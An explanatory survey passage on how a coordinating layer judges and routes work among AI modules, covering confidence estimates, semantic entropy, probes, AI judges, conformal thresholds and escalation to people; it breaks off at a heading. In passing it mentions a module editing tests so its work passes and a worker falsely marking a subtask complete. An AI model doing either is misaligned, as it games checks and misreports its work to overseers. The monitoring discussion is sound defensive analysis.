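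Kaddour and colleagues got the best AUROC for each model, 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, by taking the higher of the estimates from before and after each attempt. This method was also the most overconfident for both models, but a coordinating layer could correct the overconfidence.

The right correction also depends on when the model reports. Opus 4.5's estimates were 31 points too high a quarter of the way through an attempt and 10 points too low at three quarters. Subtracting 31 points from every estimate would have turned its average late estimate of 17% into an impossible −14%.

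### Training for better self-reports

In the SWE-Bench experiment, Barkan and colleagues told ten models that their estimates mattered more than their success on the tasks, but all ten were still overconfident. Developers can instead reward accurate estimates during training, an approach that Kaddour and colleagues attribute to Damani and colleagues (2025).

A simple version penalises a model by the square of the gap between its stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.30 if it always states 100% and 0.21 if it always states 70%. It can reduce the penalty further only by giving its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. This training therefore rewards a model for detecting signs of failure, which correcting its scores afterwards cannot do.

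Kaddour and colleagues suggest training separate models to recognise failure from the record of an agent's work. The main difficulty is getting enough graded examples. Programs can test code automatically, but a company training a module to judge its own answers about contracts would probably have to pay a lawyer to grade them.

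## Judging competence from the work produced

Once module A has begun work on the question about the cleaners, the coordinating layer can judge A's competence from more than the request and A's own estimate. It can examine the probabilities A assigned to its words, have A answer again, inspect A's internal activity, run a test, or show the answer to another model. These checks differ greatly in how much computation they need, and each misses some kinds of error.

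### Token probabilities

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and picking one. The layer can average the log probabilities of the tokens A picked, and a low average suggests that A was unsure. It can also calculate the entropy at each step, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Neither score requires running the model again, provided that the model's supplier discloses the probabilities.

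However, the probabilities reflect wording as well as content. If A always answers that leaving costs nothing but divides its probability equally among "free", "at no charge" and "without a fee", A looks unsure even though only its phrasing varies. Averaging the probabilities across a reply can also hide uncertainty about the most important detail. In a 40-word reply about an exit fee, the amount takes up only a few tokens, so a wild guess at it barely changes the score.

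### Agreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure of uncertainty about meaning alone. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Another model then groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

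H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. The standard version also uses the token probabilities, but the two perform about equally well.

Say the layer asks A five times what it would cost to end the cleaners' contract. A replies "Leaving is free", "There is no charge", "It won't cost anything", "You would pay one month's fee" and "There is a £500 penalty". The first three share a meaning, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46, or about 1.37 bits. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 2.32 if each had a different one. An entropy based on exact wording would be 2.32 here, and it would still be 2.32 if all five answers meant that leaving is free but were worded differently.

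Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten answers per question on 30 combinations of model and question set. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

Sampling takes a lot of computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five samples take 6 times as much as a single answer, and ten take 11 times as much. Long texts require even more, because they contain many claims that can be right or wrong separately. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split them into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question.

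The grouping can go wrong too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. A small sample can also miss a meaning. If A would mention a fee one time in ten, the chance that no answer mentions it is 59% with five answers and 35% with ten. *SENECA* (2026) proposes a way to estimate entropy that allows for the answers missing from a small sample.

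More recent tests show how much the results depend on the questions. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy for one old model, Falcon-7B, ranged from 0.67 on general knowledge to 0.83 on biomedical questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for semantic entropy on one question set, where average token entropy did about as well, at 0.69. On another set, where about 98% of the answers were wrong, semantic entropy scored 0.46, no better than chance.

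Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to competence. If a question has several correct answers, a model that knows them all may give a different one each time. When *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) mixed in questions with other sources of uncertainty, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell by 0.02 to 0.10 for three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

### Why stable mistakes escape

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right variant on one attempt and a similar, wrong one on the next. The researchers say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

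If A gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the chance that five samples all repeat it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If A gives it 98% of the time, the chance is about 90%. When all five samples agree, semantic entropy is zero and the layer accepts the wrong answer. Taking more samples hardly helps, because the samples differ only in the random draw and the mistake has the same cause in all of them.

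The missing amendment is such a cause. If A's search returns only the main contract, all five answers will probably agree that leaving is free, because that is the correct conclusion from the incomplete file.

### Classifiers on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for each of four small models. Each probe learned from graded answers which patterns of activity, as the model processed a question, preceded a mistake. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but the company needs graded examples to train it and access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give.

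The table shows the AUROC of each signal on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither entropy nor the probe is better for every model. Qwen often repeated the same answer, right or wrong, so many of its mistakes had an entropy of almost zero. The probe gave these answers a range of scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

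This matters most to a company that wants a low error rate and will accept fewer answers to get it. Suppose 60 of A's answers have zero entropy and 12 of them are wrong. Even the strictest entropy threshold accepts all 60, with an error rate of 20%. If a probe flags ten of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones, the layer can keep the other 42, of which two are wrong, an error rate of about 5%.

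Phillips and colleagues found that for Ministral on biomedical questions, no threshold on entropy alone brought errors down to 15% without rejecting nearly everything. Combining entropy with the probe reduced the lowest error rate the system could reach. The combination also usually did better than entropy alone across the three question sets and four models. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the probe did not reliably help the system meet a chosen error rate. The results may not carry over to long documents, since all of the questions had short answers, or to larger models.

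A probe can also fail when the tasks change. A similar classifier tested by Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.687, and did worse when it was trained and tested on different sets of questions. If the company trains a probe on cleaning and catering contracts, it should grade a new sample before relying on that probe for software licences.

### Disagreement between modules

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. The second model processes the answer without writing its own, so this takes much less computation than sampling, and it needs no graded examples. On the academic questions in MMLU, the measure separated right from wrong answers better than the first model's own entropy did for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

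Disagreement between models seems to work best when combined with other signals. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines it with the variation among a model's own answers. For three small models, disagreement alone had an AUROC of between 0.45 and 0.52, about what guessing would give. Adding it to the variation measure raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77 for Mistral and from 0.81 to 0.83 for Gemma, but lowered it slightly for Llama. The combination was particularly useful on question sets where models were often confident and wrong, because repeated sampling misses those errors.

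If modules A and B disagree about the exit fee, at least one of them is wrong, but the layer needs a third source, such as the lawyer or the text of the amendment, to determine which. Agreement is weak evidence if both models worked from the same incomplete file, and having B run its own search would make the comparison more informative. If all the models make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't expose it, and a new search may not either.

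### Executable tests

An executable test is a program that runs the work or checks it against fixed rules. A programmer can write tests for a piece of software, and the layer can run them on every repair that a module proposes. Running the tests usually takes seconds or minutes. Most of the effort goes into writing them, but a company can reuse them on every later attempt and with every module.

A test result depends on what the work does, so a confident explanation won't make a broken program pass. But a test covers only what its author thought of. If the company had a program check that each termination letter gives at least 60 days' notice, the program would pass a letter to the cleaners that gives enough notice but overlooks the exit fee. The layer must also prevent modules from editing the tests, since a module that can edit a test can pass it without doing the task.

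### Judgement by another model

When no program can check the work, the layer can have another model judge it. The judge may score one answer or choose between two, and it may receive the record of the work as well as the result. This requires at least one more model call, and using a strong judge can cost more than producing the answer did. BEST-Route, a system that Moslem and Kelleher describe, limits the cost by using a small scoring model to choose the best of several answers from a cheap module.

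A judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgement in long tasks, therefore presents every pair in both orders and counts a question as correct only if the model picks the better option both times. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule, and always picking the first option scores zero. A coordinating layer could also present each pair in both orders and disregard any choice that changes with the order, though this would double the number of judging calls.

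The judge may also apply the wrong standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared how often people or models preferred each system's clinical advice with the advice's scores on safety criteria. Some of the most preferred systems had substantial rates of safety failures and negative average scores for accuracy and harmlessness, while some safer systems ranked much lower in preference. A layer that uses a judge to pick the better reply may therefore select a more appealing reply over a safer one.

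### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge work that has no answer key, using AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Each model had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

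Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and no other model did significantly better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at other work, scored near chance. The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points, so their ranking means little.

Baig and colleagues found two faults in how the models judged proposals. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall accuracy of 60% was scored the same way, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18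 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

More computation helped Fable, which rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, but no other model improved consistently. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave the researchers too little time, about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable wrote few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers had 150 minutes for every 15 proposals, which matches the reader's estimate. People and models might both do better with more time and a search tool.

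The human figure of 77% also applies only to clear cases. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Other scientists' preferences are similarly hard to predict. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained models on scientists' ratings of hypotheses written by AI. The models' accuracy on new pairs levelled off at about 60%, and a model with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 14 billion.

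A judge that picks the better draft 60% of the time can make a coordinating layer worse. If the contract-law model writes the better draft in 70% of cases, the company should use that model's draft every time instead of letting the judge choose.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Passing work to a verifier makes sense only if checking is easier or more reliable than doing the task. This is often true of software, where a repair that takes a module hours to find may take a minute to test. It is even clearer for formal proofs, because a proof checker is a program that confirms each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it can verify in minutes a proof that took years to find. Somebody still has to confirm that the tests cover what users need, or that the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant to prove.

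Checking advice can be as hard as giving it. If a module reports that leaving a cleaning contract is free, a lawyer checking the answer has to make sure that no later document adds a fee, which is most of the original task. If the module instead reports an exit fee and cites an amendment, the answer is much easier to check, because the lawyer can open the amendment and find the clause. A coordinating layer can therefore require a source for every claim. For "there is no fee", which is a claim about the whole file, it can require a list of the documents searched.

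The evidence that would settle whether a research proposal is good does not exist yet when the proposal is written. Models do much better when they can gather that evidence as they work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research tasks with measurable results. Each model designed experiments, another model ran them, and the first used the results to choose what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

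The two benchmarks test different skills, so feedback alone may not explain the difference. But they suggest that a layer should rely on a module more for research with measurable results than for choosing what to research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes a similar distinction within AI safety. Modules can take on tasks where success is an easily verified number, such as how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. It is harder to measure whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models, and people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

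### Monitoring progress in long tasks

Waiting for a finished answer can be wasteful in a task with many steps, because a module may repeat the same failed search 50 times and never produce anything to check. Microsoft researchers addressed this in 2024 with Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four workers and keeps two written records called ledgers.

The first ledger holds the facts and the plan. For the cleaners, it would list what the company knows (60 days' notice), what a worker must look up (any amendments), what someone must work out (the final cost), and any guesses, followed by the planned steps. The second ledger tracks progress. After every step, the orchestrator records whether the task is complete, whether the workers are repeating the same steps, whether they are making progress, who should act next, and with what instruction.

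The orchestrator raises a counter each time it finds a loop or a lack of progress. Once the counter passes a small limit, the orchestrator reviews what went wrong, revises the facts and the plan, and restarts the workers with cleared histories. Otherwise, a worker whose history is full of failed searches may go on producing similar ones. The method needs an extra model call per step, and because a model judges the progress, that judgement has the weaknesses described above.

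*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that operates computers and phones from images of the screen. Its orchestrator keeps the goal, the plan, the status of each part, the history of its exchanges with the worker, and the latest screenshots. The system adds a validator, a model that checks the worker's reasoning, actions, proposed answer and recent screenshots before the worker may stop. If the validator rejects the answer, the worker continues, using the validator's feedback. When the worker reports back, the orchestrator can accept the result, have it refined, or make a new plan.

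A stall counter detects a worker that can't finish its task, and a validator can stop one that finishes too early. The full Surfer 2 system completed 60.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of 369 automatically graded desktop tasks. A new plan does not undo earlier steps, because open applications and web sessions carry over from one attempt to the next. If the first attempt sent the cleaners a letter, the revised plan has to account for that letter.

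The layer can also detect a stall by counting, without asking a model about progress. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, suggest a measure of the remaining work, such as

Φ = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries

The layer reports a stall if the run has not ended and Φ has not fallen at any step within a set window. Paduraru and colleagues present this as a design and have not yet reported experiments with it.

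The rule takes little compute but can easily give the wrong result. If a worker finds the amendment, the orchestrator may add a subtask to calculate the exit fee, so Φ rises even though the work has just made its most important advance. If one worker keeps closing a subtask and another keeps reopening it, Φ alternates between, say, 4 and 3, and the alarm never sounds because Φ falls at every other step. The layer could catch this loop by checking instead whether Φ has reached a new low within the window.

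Neither version catches a subtask that a worker wrongly marks as complete. If module A finds only the main contract but marks "find all contract documents" as complete, Φ falls and the run appears to be going well. To catch the mistake, the layer has to require evidence for the step, such as a list of every file in the cleaners' folder, and compare it with the files A opened.

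## What a graded test set can guarantee, and what shared failure rules out

A confidence score or a verifier's rating only ranks a module's answers. The company still has to choose the score above which the coordinating layer accepts an answer, and it may want a guarantee that fewer than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. The lawyer can grade a sample of the accepted answers, but a low error rate in the sample is not enough for that guarantee, because a small sample can contain few errors by luck.

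### Certifying one threshold

The company can ask how likely such a good sample would be if the true error rate were exactly 5%. With n accepted answers, the probability of at most k errors is

P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. The threshold passes if P is 5% or less. The company can then state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, because a threshold with a true error rate of 5% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

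Suppose the lawyer grades 300 accepted answers and finds 6 wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample this size would have 6 or fewer errors only 0.7% of the time, so the threshold passes. The same calculation puts the error rate below about 3.9%, with 95% confidence.

Suppose instead that the lawyer grades 60 answers and finds one wrong. The observed error rate is 1.7% instead of 2%, but a threshold with a true error rate of 5% would produce one error or none in 19% of such samples. The threshold fails because the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 7.7%. A sample with no errors needs at least 59 answers to pass, and a sample with one error needs at least 93.

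### Trying many thresholds

The test assumes that the company chose the threshold before seeing the grades. If it tries 20 thresholds and uses whichever one passes, that threshold may have passed by luck. If all 20 had a true error rate of 5% and the company tested each on a separate sample, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. That chance is lower if the company tests them all on the same answers, but it can still be well above 5%.

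The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% among the tests, so each of the 20 thresholds has to pass at 0.25%. To pass, a threshold can then have at most five errors in 300 answers.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The company tests the strictest threshold first, continues with lower ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure, keeping the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full 5%, because the company can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes. But if the strictest threshold accepts too few answers, such as 50, it can't pass, and the testing ends immediately.

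*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used this method in a cascade of three models that judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each model predicted several times, with different examples of human choices in the prompt, and its average probability served as its confidence. The cascade abstained if even the strongest judge, GPT-4, had low confidence.

Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using 500 pairs that people had graded, aiming for 90% confidence that at least 85% of the judgments would match people's preferences. The cascade met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It judged 63% of the pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those judgments. When they skipped the binomial test and gave GPT-4 the lowest threshold that reached 85% in the sample, it met the target only 54% of the time.

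The same problem arises when a company chooses among whole routing policies. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, used the stored answers in RouterBench to pick the cheapest policy that met targets for maximum error rate and minimum share of requests answered on a test sample. On fresh data from the same source, the chosen policy missed at least one target 32% of the time. The cheapest policies tend to be close to the limits, so some of them pass by luck. A procedure that corrected for testing many policies reduced the failures to 0.12%, but it approved a policy in only 78% of cases, compared with 92% without the correction.

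### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold so that the expected rate of some kind of failure stays within a limit α. For accepted errors, a threshold passes if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of graded tasks and k is the number on which the layer accepted a wrong answer. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the layer accepts a wrong answer on the next task too. The company can use the lowest threshold that passes without a further correction, because lowering a threshold never reduces the number of accepted errors.

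This guarantee is weaker than the binomial one in two ways. It holds on average over all the test sets a company might have drawn, so a company with an unrepresentative sample may exceed the limit. It also counts errors as a share of all tasks, including those the layer passes on. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of those 10 wrong. Its error rate is 20% on the questions it accepts but 2% on all 100.

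Suppose the company grades module A's answers to 300 questions, and a threshold accepts 100 of those answers, including 14 wrong ones. The threshold meets a 5% limit because 15/301 is just under 5%, but 14% of the answers employees receive from A are wrong.

Sun and colleagues count errors this way because the error shares from each stage of a cascade add up to the total. They give each stage part of the overall error limit and test it on its own graded data, which shows which stage is at fault when a cascade fails. In tests with three models, every stage passed on three question sets, and the cascade was 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points more accurate than one with only an overall check. However, the overall limit was 45%, so a cascade could have passed while accepting wrong answers to almost half of all questions.

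Other conformal routers call several models and limit the risk that all of them are wrong. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) ranks models by how many sample questions each gets right that the earlier ones missed. It then calls them in that order until it has called enough for the question. On nine of ten question sets, with a 5% limit on that risk, it needed the fewest calls of the five routers compared.

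But a right answer among several helps little unless the layer can recognise it. On the academic questions in MMLU, with a 10% limit, CopRoute called three models per question on average. It got 81.0% of the questions right at $1.90 per thousand, while the best single model got 81.4% right at $1.43 per thousand.

### When future tasks differ

All these guarantees assume that the graded tasks and future tasks are, in effect, drawn at random from the same collection. Suppose 270 of the 300 accepted answers in the first example concerned contracts without amendments and were all correct, while the other 30 concerned amended contracts and six of those were wrong. The overall error rate is 2%. If half of the accepted answers later concern amended contracts, the error rate rises to 10%, although module A has not changed and the certificate was correct when the company issued it.

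In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much a router's signal can weaken on unfamiliar tasks. Using stored replies from 44 models to 393 harmful requests, they predicted from each request which models would reply harmfully. The average AUROC was 0.856 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training data, but 0.651 when they came from categories left out of training.

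Even choosing a single best model became less reliable with held-out categories. Bhatti and Vaddina compared models in pairs and picked the one that looked safer in training. The chosen model replied harmfully more often than whichever model proved safer in the test, by 0.3 percentage points with a random split and 4.5 points with held-out categories.

When Kasa and colleagues applied a threshold from one question set to another, the risk rose for every router they compared. Resetting the threshold with graded questions from the new set restored the guarantee.

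A multi-model system can also cause the change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated sets of candidate answers so that 90% would contain the right one. When the model was also given wrong answers that other models all agreed on, only 74% of the sets contained the right answer, even though the questions were the same. If the company tests module B alone and later lets it read module A's draft, the earlier guarantee may no longer hold.

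In long tasks, each step depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent random draws. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a system that hands individual steps from a small model to a larger one. The system calibrates its confidence on past steps, but the paper points out that good average calibration does not limit the risk of a wrong handover.

A guarantee can still hold after the workload changes. Jung and colleagues' cascade met its targets more than 90% of the time even when the replies it judged came from different chatbots than those in the graded sample. A change can also make a threshold too strict. In *Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling the cost and carbon use of agents, a limit set using short conversations covered 98.8% of long ones instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. Updating the limit after each result brought coverage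 back to 90%. The company could update its threshold in the same way only if someone kept grading new answers.

Certifying each kind of task separately protects against a change in the mix of tasks, as long as the kinds themselves stay the same. But it requires far more grading. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accepted answers a company must grade to have an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, certifying one kind of task takes 179 answers, while certifying 50 kinds takes 450 for each. If the true rate is 9%, 50 kinds take 13,407 each. The company's 30 answers about amended contracts would be far too few.

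### The ceiling on choosing among answers

A better threshold or router can't help with a task that every module gets wrong. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of such tasks. A router, a cascade or a majority vote returns an answer that one of the modules gave, so on these tasks it must return a wrong one. Its accuracy over all tasks is therefore at most 1 − β. An oracle router reaches this ceiling, because it finds a right answer whenever there is one. The largest possible improvement is

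maximum gain = (1 − β) − accuracy of the single best module

If the company's best module gets 90% of questions right and β is 4%, no such policy can add more than 6 percentage points. Trained routers have achieved little of the possible gain.

In June 2026, Chen measured β for several pools of models, including a pool of 67 models from 21 providers. The table gives the results with 95% intervals.

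| Question set | Models | All models wrong | β | Single best module | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and general knowledge | 15 | 16 of 480 | 3.3% (1.9–5.4) | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| Harder academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 15 | 6 of 200 | 3.0% (1.1–6.4) | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
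| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to 3) | 84.6% | 100% |

The intervals are wide because the models rarely all failed together. For programming, five shared failures are consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 82% to 97%. Chen uses the lower end of the interval for β to find a limit that a company can rely on. On MATH-500 this is 3.0%, so the ceiling is at most 97.0% and the gain over the best model is at most 13.4 points. If running a router would cost more than that gain is worth, the company can drop the idea before training one.

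Multiple-choice questions also lower β, because in a large pool at least one model is likely to guess the right answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found only 160 questions that all 37 older models failed, about 1.3% of the more than 12,000 questions, which had up to ten options. When Chen removed the options from the GPQA science questions, all 18 models failed the same 10 of 79, or 12.7%. Five AI judges marked those answers by majority vote. The figure would have been 3.8% if one judge's approval had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had to approve. Faulty grading can also inflate β.

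β also depends on chance, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, collected 30 answers to each MATH-500 problem from each of three models, two of which wrote out long reasoning first. At least one model solved every problem at least once. With only one answer per model, the ceiling was between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 answers was used. Three answers from the smallest model were as likely to include a right one as one answer from each of the three models. A company with a reliable verifier may therefore gain as much from repeating a strong module as from adding others.

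### Why pairwise correlation does not reveal the ceiling

In a pool of three or more models, the correlations between pairs of models' errors do not determine β. Companies often judge a pool by these correlations, assuming that a low correlation leaves more for a router to gain. The table adapts an example from Josef Chen's proof to four questions and modules A, B and C.

| Question | Modules that are wrong if β is 0% | Modules that are wrong if β is 25% |
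|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both columns, each module gets two questions wrong, and any two modules are wrong together on exactly one. The modules' errors are uncorrelated in both columns, but an oracle router would answer 100% of the questions correctly in one column and 75% in the other.

Josef Chen found a similar gap in real results. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted a β of 2.1% on MATH-500, but the measured rate was 5.2%. Using every pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%, probably because nearly every model fails on the same few problems, a pattern that correlations between pairs do not fully capture. To find β, a company has to run all its modules on the same graded tasks and count the shared failures.

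### When models share the same wrong answer

Pairwise comparisons are still useful for judging whether agreement between models is evidence that they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

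Shared wrong answers can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model, even when the ceiling is high. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of legal questions, so β was only 1.6%. But when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

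Weak members can also outvote a strong one. Josef Chen tried every group of three from the 15 models and found that, on the harder questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. Voting did better among models of similar accuracy, where three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

Shared errors also mislead AI judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. If module B checks module A's answers, B's approval is weakest as evidence on the questions that both get wrong.

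### What the ceiling does not cover

The ceiling applies when the modules, their tools and their information are fixed, and the policy returns one of the modules' answers. A better search tool could lower β, for instance by finding the cleaners' amendment when every module has only the main contract.

Giving reviewers separate sources of evidence can help more than giving them different models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers voting on whether to approve an action, using faulty evidence. When all three read the same evidence, using different models reduced unsafe approvals only from 97.3% to 96.8%. Separate sources of evidence reduced them to 6.7%. The simulation used preset rules for how faults spread, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than measure how real models behave.

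An orchestrator can also succeed where every module fails alone. If module A can find the amendment but misreads the fee, and the contract-law model can read the fee but can't search the files, the orchestrator may get a right answer by giving each the part it can do. Fusion, in which a model combines several answers into a new one, can have the same effect. If one answer has the right notice period but the wrong fee, and another has the reverse, combining their correct parts gives a right answer. Fusion can also go wrong, for instance by combining the two wrong parts.

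Escalating to the lawyer can also raise accuracy above 1 − β, because a person outside the pool may know the answer. Abstention can't do that, since an unanswered question doesn't count as right, but it can keep shared failures from reaching employees. Even if β is 10%, a layer that declines enough of the questions its modules get wrong can keep the error rate among its accepted answers below 5%.

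## Rerouting, advice, fallback and escalation to people

When a coordinating layer detects that a module has reached its limit, it has to choose a response that fits the cause. If module A's search did not cover the folder that holds the amendment, repeating the same search will probably fail again. The table lists seven responses, and the layer can use the cost rule described earlier to choose among those that fit.

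| Response | Cause of failure it fits | What must travel with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A temporary fault or a random slip | The request, and a record of any action whose result is unknown |
| Send to another module | A missing skill that the other module has | The request, the documents found, and a list of what the first module searched |
| Consult a stronger model | Poor judgement by a module that has the right tools | The full record of the work so far |
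| Split the task | Several parts, each within a different module's competence | The inputs for each part, and any limits the parts share |
| Switch to a simple safe procedure | A next step too risky to leave to any module | What the module has already sent, changed or promised |
| Abstain | Missing information, or no option worth its price | An explanation to the user of what is missing |
| Hand to a person | A need for authority, or for knowledge no module has | The evidence, the decision required and the deadline |

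Retrying takes little effort, but it is risky once a module can act on the world. Suppose A emails a notice to the cleaners, and the mail server stops responding before it confirms delivery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a blind retry can duplicate an action whose result the agent has not observed. The layer should check the sent folder before it retries or hands the task to another module.

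It can also help to leave A's finding of no fee out of the handover, because the contract-law model may simply adopt it. That model is more likely to notice that A never looked for amendments if it receives only the question, the files and a list of the folders A searched. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others, so intervening on a false alarm can lose a correct answer as well as waste money.

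### Anthropic's advisor tool

When a cheap executor model calls its stronger advisor through Anthropic's tool, the advisor receives no question and has to infer from the transcript what help the executor needs. A failed call doesn't stop the run. If the advisor is overloaded or the transcript is too long for it, the executor receives an error and continues without advice. A company should therefore count failed calls, especially on long tasks.

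In April 2026, Anthropic reported results with Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, advice raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. Advice can save money when a good plan lets the executor skip some steps. On BrowseComp, a 1,266-problem test of web research, advice raised Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. Haiku with advice scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less.

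These are Anthropic's own figures, and the programming comparison changed more than whether Sonnet had an advisor. Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone. With the advisor, it ran without extended reasoning and followed instructions that Anthropic had written for coding with an advisor, so the gain may not come from the advice alone. The Haiku comparison better isolates the advisor's effect, because Haiku ran without extended reasoning both times and did not receive the special instructions.

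Executors often ask for help too rarely, particularly when programming. Anthropic tried adding a short reminder if the executor had not consulted the advisor in its first step. This raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the executor would normally have waited until at least its seventh step, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, as an advisor that reads the transcript too early has little information to work with.

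### An independent test

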